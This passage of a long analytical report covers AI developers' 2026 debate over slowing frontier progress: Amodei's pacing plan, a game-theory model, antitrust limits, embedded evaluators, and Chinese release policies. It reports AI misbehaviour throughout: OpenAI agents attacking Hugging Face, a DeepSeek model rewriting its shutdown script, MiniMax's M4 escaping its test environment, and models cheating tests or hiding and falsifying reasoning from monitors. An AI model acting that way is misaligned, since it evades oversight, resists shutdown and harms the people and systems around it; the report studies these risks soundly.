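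The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 8 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the main attack ended (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The evidence for this danger is better than for most of the companies' warnings. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week of July, and its own report left out the instructions it had given the agents. But OpenAI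 had no obvious reason to invent an account that made it look careless.

Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. People disagree about how much worse the next case could be. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory", as Defense One (2026) reported.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for a slowdown. Days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

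In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second reason is the Hugging Face attack, which made him worry that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's models had caused similar, less severe incidents, so he does not treat the attack as OpenAI's problem alone.

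The attack is publicly documented, but outsiders could check little of the claim about faster progress because the best evidence for it is internal to the companies. The forecast about the internet is Amodei's guess.

He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent it. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training them.

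His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
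- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei insists that the United States can slow down without losing its lead over China. That lead may be only about three months, based on Raschka's estimate for open-weight models. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept going, a three-month lead would disappear in six months, well short of the year or two Amodei wants. The real lead could be longer, since the estimate leaves out unreleased models, and Amodei relies on chip controls to make up the rest. His plan is much less risky if those controls work or if China slows down too.

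### Who agreed

Sam Altman agreed the same day, writing that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported the idea. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). His agreement had the least support from employees, since few at xAI had signed the July letter.

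David Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted to discipline developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, rather than through a system of government approval. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, took this to mean that the companies had never needed Washington's permission.

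President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*) and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). The next day he denied playing down the risks but complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres (ABC News, 2026, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and judged that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass major safety laws before a serious incident.

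### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. It had just made a profit for two quarters in a row and was reportedly telling investors that it could compete for $30 trillion in revenue. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) lists these facts and concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks Anthropic was winning the race, so a slowdown could protect its position.

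A slowdown could also save developers money. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Every large developer would probably welcome lower training bills if it knew its rivals were also cutting back.

Critics could also point to the companies' conduct. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training after their incidents while reportedly working on stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after the essay, and Epoch AI found that the model scored above the earlier trend on its capabilities index. Pacing in Amodei's sense allows new releases, but he had not specified a pace to which Anthropic could be held.

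Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. This could hurt the company, because evaluators can find embarrassing problems and publish them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture also agreed to invest at least $1 billion each over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. But Anthropic did not commit in September to slowing down alone.

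Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that good intentions weaken under commercial pressure, so a company should not design the rules for its own industry. He argues that Amodei's proposals all help Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them if they got in its way. Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei also asked governments to require every frontier developer to admit evaluators. Anthropic would still start with an advantage if its existing practices became law.

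### When two rivals would both slow down

If slowing down is good for business, the companies might do it without new laws. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when two firms that care only about profit would do so.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning alignment research and society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds safety. When the leading firm's capability does, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk may grow with the gap. Before a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival at B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). A firm's own progress helps it more than its rival's progress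 hurts it, so α is greater than β.

Suppose each firm's capability starts level with its safety, and the disaster rate is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead. Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race, but at only g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to profit growth but brings a disaster rate of λ, so both firms are better off pacing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

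That is not enough to make either firm slow down alone. A firm that slows while its rival races loses (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, and it makes the world safe only until the rival catches up. If its rival is racing, it will keep racing too unless λ exceeds that larger amount.

For example, let α be 0.6 a year and β be 0.4. A disaster rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster in a year.

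| What firms do in equilibrium | Disaster rate if g is 0.5 | Disaster rate if g is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Race; lasting restraint is not stable | below 0.10 | below 0.05 |
| Either race or pace, depending on what each expects | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Pace; an unconditional race is not stable | above 0.30 | above 0.15 |

In the first row, two firms would race even at a 9 per cent yearly chance of disaster, because they count only their own lost profits. In the middle row, each firm would be better off if both paced, but neither gains by slowing first if the other is determined to race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout.

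Public statements like Amodei's and Altman's could matter most in that middle range, because they might change what each company expects of the other. The firms can also sustain pacing through a threat that if either one races, both will race forever. Faster safety research also helps because pacing then sacrifices less growth. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that safety research could backfire by leading states to take more risks, so the two models support different policies.

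Secrecy makes restraint harder. In a second version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If g is 0.5 and firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year, restraint at a disaster rate of 0.12 can last only if the delay is at most about six months. At a rate of 0.20, it can last with a delay of almost three years. A race remains possible no matter how short the delay is.

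The model leaves out several things central to Amodei's case. Top speed never rises, so AI cannot accelerate AI research. Safety advances at the same rate however much time and money the firms spend on it, whereas Amodei wants to use the delay for safety work. In the version with secrecy, a hidden AI model poses no danger until the firm deploys it, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. The model also has only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh do point out that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about public harm as well as profits.

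The leader also bears most of the burden in this model, because it waits while the follower catches up. If Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf believes, a slowdown on those terms would not have preserved its lead, though an agreement that froze every developer's position would have.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

An agreement would be the easiest way to make each company expect restraint from the others, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between competitors to hold back better products resembles the cartels the law was meant to stop. Violators can face criminal charges and can have to pay customers triple damages.

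A safety motive may not protect the developers under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be too harmful to allow. Developers would have a better chance of defending shared testing standards than a shared limit on the pace of development, and Amodei's second step includes both.

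Sacks was right that any company could slow down by itself, but his advice did not solve the antitrust problem of companies agreeing to slow down together. Developers are allowed to lobby together for a law and then obey it, which helps explain why they turned to the federal government. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Some critics fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A law that limited risky training without letting competitors coordinate prices or product launches would reduce that danger.

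### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had desks, company equipment and use of internal tools. As Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can, however, require METR to remove some sensitive details.

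Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why outsiders need this kind of access. Testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and much of the risk depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it.

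On 16 November, OpenAI announced its version, a set of pilot agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules on the scope of each project, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays before an evaluator publishes.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | What they can examine | Reporting |
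|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Three people, six days | The Hugging Face attack, 7–13 July | Published, with no important redactions except where noted |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Employee-like access | No company veto, but some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Alignment during training, testing and internal use, within set limits | May explain the limits on its work |
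| Transluce at OpenAI | A team, six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Advises the company and the public |

OpenAI's pilot fell short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive than that promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but noted that OpenAI cited a weaker pledge rather than Altman's promise: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pilot could still grow into what Altman described. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to disclose the limits of its work as essential.

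Anthropic's broader access also had limits. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which was the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what METR could and could not discuss.

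Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and the redactions also protect it from competitors. They show a problem for any deal to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can cooperate more easily when they see each other's hidden progress, but details of that progress may help a rival move faster. An evaluator working inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping their promises without revealing the others' methods. That would work only if the companies trusted the evaluator's judgement.

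Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

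Karpf argues that pay threatens evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he predicts that an evaluator doing similar work nearby for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. Evaluators whom the industry pays well, he adds, will depend on it. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have power because the law places them in banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such evaluators or deciding what they should see. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which makes it an awkward choice of evaluator.

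Public funding and a legal right of access would answer the strongest of these objections. Until embedded evaluators have both, they can reveal problems but cannot make a company fix them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

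The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

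Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from a trusted evaluator. But the firings came four weeks after Altman promised outsiders the same access as an employee, and they gave staff who were unsure of the rules a new reason to say less. OpenAI's November agreements include a section on discussions with employees.

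### What slowed down, and what did not

OpenAI did more to slow down before Amodei's essay than in the weeks after it. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that month that the company had slowed its frontier development. In early September it delayed the launch of Astra to strengthen its safeguards. These delays are better evidence that the attack frightened OpenAI than that Amodei persuaded it. Anthropic's six-week delay came at the end of November. None of these delays was part of a known agreement between companies to move at the same speed.

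During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for an attack by the other. It falls far short of Amodei's third step because it would not limit how fast either country develops AI or let either one inspect the other's developers.

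### The November principles

In his second essay, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic would begin following parts of this framework voluntarily.

Two of his positions count against the charge of regulatory capture. He wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm they cause. A company mainly looking for protection would have asked for one national rule and a shield against lawsuits. He also answered Sacks by arguing that liability is necessary but not enough, because it would be little use after a catastrophe larger than a company could pay for.

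Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills to tighten chip controls on China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported the bills and Amodei's positions on state law and liability, but thought that even the best practices Anthropic hoped others would copy were badly inadequate. He argued that Anthropic, by trying to lead on both capability and safety, pushed its competitors to race on both. Amodei acknowledged part of this, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

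The speed limit on self-improvement may be the hardest principle to enforce. Regulators would have to measure how much AI was accelerating a company's research, and in November both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were still very unsure how to interpret the evidence. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it could miss a company that made much faster progress with the same chips.

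## Chinese developers and regulators restrict their own AI

The developers that withheld or restricted models in the earlier cases were all American. In late 2026 Chinese developers took similar steps. DeepSeek set conditions for publishing the weights of its most capable models, and MiniMax kept some abilities of its newest model from the public. China's commerce ministry proposed controls on exports of AI technology, partly to prevent misuse. Safety framing is therefore not unique to American companies. But Chinese developers had won many of their users by giving models away, so restricting models could drive some of those users away.

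### The uses of openness

Chinese developers turned to open weights after two shocks in late 2022. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the US government restricted exports of the most powerful training chips in October and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs were not happening in China, where the government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier. Companies that were short of chips and late to the market needed to offer something OpenAI did not, and free weights were an obvious choice.

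DeepSeek describes openness as a public good. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the company argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, let outsiders examine a model and let users keep their data under local control. DeepSeek adds that defenders can adapt open models and so depend less on any single system. Hugging Face's staff adapted a Chinese model in this way after the July break-in.

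Openness also serves commercial and state interests. A foreign company that won't send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines, and the developer doesn't have to supply the chips. The Chinese state benefits when foreigners build on Chinese technology and when Chinese models help sell Chinese chips. MiniMax advertises that its M4 model, running on Huawei's 950DT chip, handles three times as much work as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's GB300 at the same output speed. MiniMax acknowledges that much of the difference comes from M4's design.

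Some developers had begun withholding model weights before they gave safety as a reason. MiniMax initially released an earlier model, M2.7, without its weights. Businesses that had run previous MiniMax models on their own machines could use M2.7 only through the company's service, and CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* advised them to reconsider the risk of relying on MiniMax.

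### How often Chinese developers publish safety tests

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, only 31 releases had a result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. Nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no matching result.

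These figures show very poor disclosure, but they are weaker evidence about testing, because a count of company disclosures can miss private tests and outside evaluations. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment that focuses on content, but companies don't have to publish the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has also run a safety benchmark since April 2024. It recruits companies through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

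The count also averages about 95 releases per company, so it probably includes many minor versions. A developer that released one model in ten sizes and published tests only for the largest could score 10 per cent, even if only the largest posed a serious risk. The share of companies that published tests for their best model would be more informative.

There seems to be no equivalent count for American developers. The nearest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, which grades companies instead of counting releases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well ahead of a second group of American and Chinese companies: xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The institute found major gaps in what the second group disclosed about risk. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese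 peers.

Some American developers disclose much more. The institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists at least six kinds of biological test that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, from long questions about making a biological threat to troubleshooting laboratory work. But xAI released Grok 4 without the results its own policy called for. The evidence for a gap between the three leading American developers and almost everyone else is stronger than the evidence for a gap between the United States and China.

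### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the company had taken the summary down, though users had saved copies. If it stays down, outsiders will find it harder to hold DeepSeek to the policy.

DeepSeek's policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*). For each danger, DeepSeek assesses what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough.

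The answer to the last question depends on how DeepSeek distributes the model. On its own website and API, it can filter requests and answers. Downloaded weights don't include those filters, so DeepSeek tests every model without them before publishing its weights, and approves publication separately from online service.

DeepSeek asked Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate a version of its V4 Pro model. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with filters and 40 per cent of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The higher rate would apply to anyone who ran the downloaded weights without adding safeguards.

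DeepSeek places each model in one of three tiers, separately for each danger.

| Tier | Ability in one area of danger | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
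| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's red lines, the levels of risk it considers unacceptable, come from a Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework that takes account of where a model will run, who might misuse it and which abilities would help them. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). None of these remedies stops training, whereas OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development in some circumstances. A policy that concentrates on release does less to address accidents during internal testing, such as the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents.

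A model's tier depends on what competitors have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. The rule has some logic, because Moonshot's release makes DeepSeek's restraint less useful. But if every developer followed it, each release could lower the requirements for the next.

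OpenAI's competitor clause rests on similar reasoning, but OpenAI must publicly acknowledge when it lowers its requirements because of a rival. DeepSeek's tier changes automatically, so the company has no such decision to announce. It promises to explain in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish the model.

The strictest tier may also rarely apply. Chinese open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, so a typical DeepSeek release would fall into L1 or L2 unless it was unusually strong in one dangerous area. The policy may therefore require DeepSeek to give up little for now. It would become a real sacrifice if DeepSeek caught up with the American leaders, when publishing the weights would also bring it the most attention.

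Even then, outsiders would have trouble checking a decision. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from departments including product and operations, and may invite outside experts (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate models from those that release them, but the company makes the final judgement itself, as OpenAI does. The business newspaper Yicai doubted that AI companies would keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicted with profit (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

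### MiniMax keeps some of M4 at home

When MiniMax launched M4 in early December, it restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions", according to an article in the state-run Global Times, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). MiniMax also delayed publishing the model's weights.

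MiniMax reported that M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks and had found serious unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. The company said M4 had also combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, and that it had strengthened its defences afterwards. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own network, but the report also makes M4 look powerful.

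Accounts differ on which MiniMax model produced the encryption results. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* attributes them to MIM, a separate model that MiniMax did not release. AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post interview in which MiniMax's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the US standards agency. NIST rejects many submissions, so breaking one may not compromise any system in use.

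MiniMax's stated reasons closely resemble those Anthropic gave for restricting Mythos. Both companies said their models could find and exploit unknown flaws, and offered the dangerous abilities to selected organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos, but the public evidence for M4's abilities comes from MiniMax itself.

The two companies also gave up different things. Anthropic lost revenue from public sales because it sold Mythos to almost nobody at first. MiniMax could sell the public version of M4 while it delayed the weights, and customers who would have run M4 themselves had to pay MiniMax or wait. Delaying weights can therefore bring a company revenue, although it may drive away users who want control over their own systems. By the costly-signal test, the delay is weak evidence of good motives, especially because MiniMax had already launched M2.7 without weights. MiniMax's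 restrictions on the abilities of the version it sells are somewhat better evidence, because they make the product less useful to paying customers.

MiniMax may have chosen only domestic institutions to avoid trouble under Chinese law, a more ordinary reason than national rivalry. Since 2021 the law has barred people from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a programme that helped foreigners find such flaws could create legal problems. Anthropic's first partners were also almost all American.

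Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot, have reportedly announced restrictions too. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that Chinese companies were balancing innovation with security, not abandoning open source. The article also dismisses American warnings about open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, as hype. That dismissal is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's account of M4, because if the model is as dangerous as the company reports, publishing its full weights would be dangerous too.

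### Export controls on 23 technologies

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry would exempt technology that developers have already published in papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

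Until a final list takes effect, companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies listed in the draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster reassured AI companies that they could carry on with their commercial efforts "as usual", Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

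The exemption for online access makes some sense as a safety measure, because a developer keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers. DeepSeek separates its two channels for the same reason. The exemption for published models is more a practical matter than a safety measure, because no ministry can recall them.

The draft also makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese companies could keep earning money from foreign users while the underlying technology stayed in China, where competitors would find it harder to copy. As a safety measure, it has the same weakness as the American order against Fable 5, which is that criminals at home could misuse a model too.

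The evidence for retaliation is mixed. The ministry acted four months after Washington used export law against Fable 5, and three months after American officials discussed sanctions over distillation. It had also used such rules as leverage before, restricting exports of recommendation algorithms in 2020 while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. But the ministry left existing open models alone, even though American start-ups rely on them. A government that mainly wanted to hurt the United States would probably have targeted those models. Whatever the ministry's motive, a licensing system would give Beijing something to bargain with later.

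The proposal could also give the Chinese government a say over future releases. A developer might need at least a simplified licence to publish weights containing a listed technology. The voluntary American testing framework of August 2026 imposed no such requirement, although the Fable order showed how quickly the US government could intervene. The Chinese government's power under the rule would depend on the final list and on how often the ministry refuses licences.

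### Beijing's plans for governing AI abroad

China describes its international proposals, like its open models, as benefiting the public. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. According to Ma, its members commit to the principles of the UN Charter, joint consultation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

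Almost any government could accept these broad aims, but they do not amount to a safety regime, because the reported terms include no limits on dangerous training, no compulsory tests and no right to inspect a developer. The organisation could still help countries that cannot train their own models to get and test AI systems. It would also give China influence over standards and give Chinese companies a friendlier market.

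American officials have focused on that influence. The White House's AI Action Plan, released a few days before Li's proposal, made countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies a goal of US policy. It said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The worry about who writes the rules is reasonable, but it does not show whether a particular rule would make AI safer.

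Some Americans see more room for agreement. John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University, a Chinese–American joint venture, told the Global Times that the two countries could cooperate on testing models, setting technical standards and reporting serious incidents. His university depends on good relations between the two countries, but each government could also benefit from cooperating in these areas without trusting the other much. The two governments have agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits.

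Each side readily treats the other's safety proposals as strategy. Liu accused Americans of turning security into a tool of rivalry. Dario Amodei insisted that any pause include China, which the Global Times dismissed as self-interest. Yet Chinese companies should prefer a pause without China, since it would let them catch up. A joint pause would require both countries to give something up, and neither could rely on it without a way to inspect the other's developers.

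## Cryptography results and models held back in late 2026

MiniMax was not the only developer with a model that could break encryption schemes. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far stronger than any they sold, and some of their employees doubted that the companies could safely release them.

### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the doubts on 24 November, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought researchers would find a way to control the new models. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies, or to stop training new ones. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

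They had two main technical worries. The first was that more capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. The second was that reading a model's written reasoning, which researchers had relied on to catch bad behaviour, could miss it entirely. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

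An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That reply commits OpenAI to very little until outsiders know what would trigger a delay. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment. The spokesperson said Anthropic had, for example, delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

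Liu (2026), in *模型太强而不敢发布*, an article for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, asked whether the reports were a warning or marketing, and noted that part of the public considered such talk a familiar form of self-praise. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its shareholders had reason to welcome news of a powerful secret model, though less so if the company might never be able to sell it. The sources also criticised their own executives, which would be unusual in a marketing campaign, but employees who own shares can profit from such claims too.

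Claims about ability are easier to check than claims about control. An unreleased Claude model helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and other mathematicians could examine the proof. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that unreleased models can escape their test environments, but the report that the newest models disguise their reasoning relies on anonymous sources.

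OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had offered outsiders something more concrete two days earlier, when he proposed that the industry track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, where lower is better. Liu gives his figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with breakthroughs in hacking and mathematics appearing below 0.8. (Perplexity cannot strictly fall below 1, so these are presumably figures for a related measure, such as its logarithm.) Sam Altman hoped companies would agree on common limits. They would first need to test their models on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. Even then, the number would indicate only how capable a model was, not how well its developer could control it.

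### What an internal model can still do

Withholding a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but someone can still steal the weights, and employees can still misuse the model. The model itself can also misbehave, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack, when they ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. Withholding a model also means fewer outsiders can notice problems, although embedded evaluators can examine some internal models.

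An internal model that let a company do 18 months of research in a year would also put it six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival, which would have no public model to distil. Mills reported that some people wanted companies to keep their best models private and let outsiders benefit through products in fields such as science and mathematics. The companies would then decide which industries benefited, and could compete in those industries themselves.

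Private use therefore makes withholding a model weaker evidence of good motives. A company that gives up sales worth 100 but gains 70 from using the model internally has sacrificed only 30. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude in 2022 was stronger evidence in this respect, because that model could do much less for the company's own research.

### The lattice results

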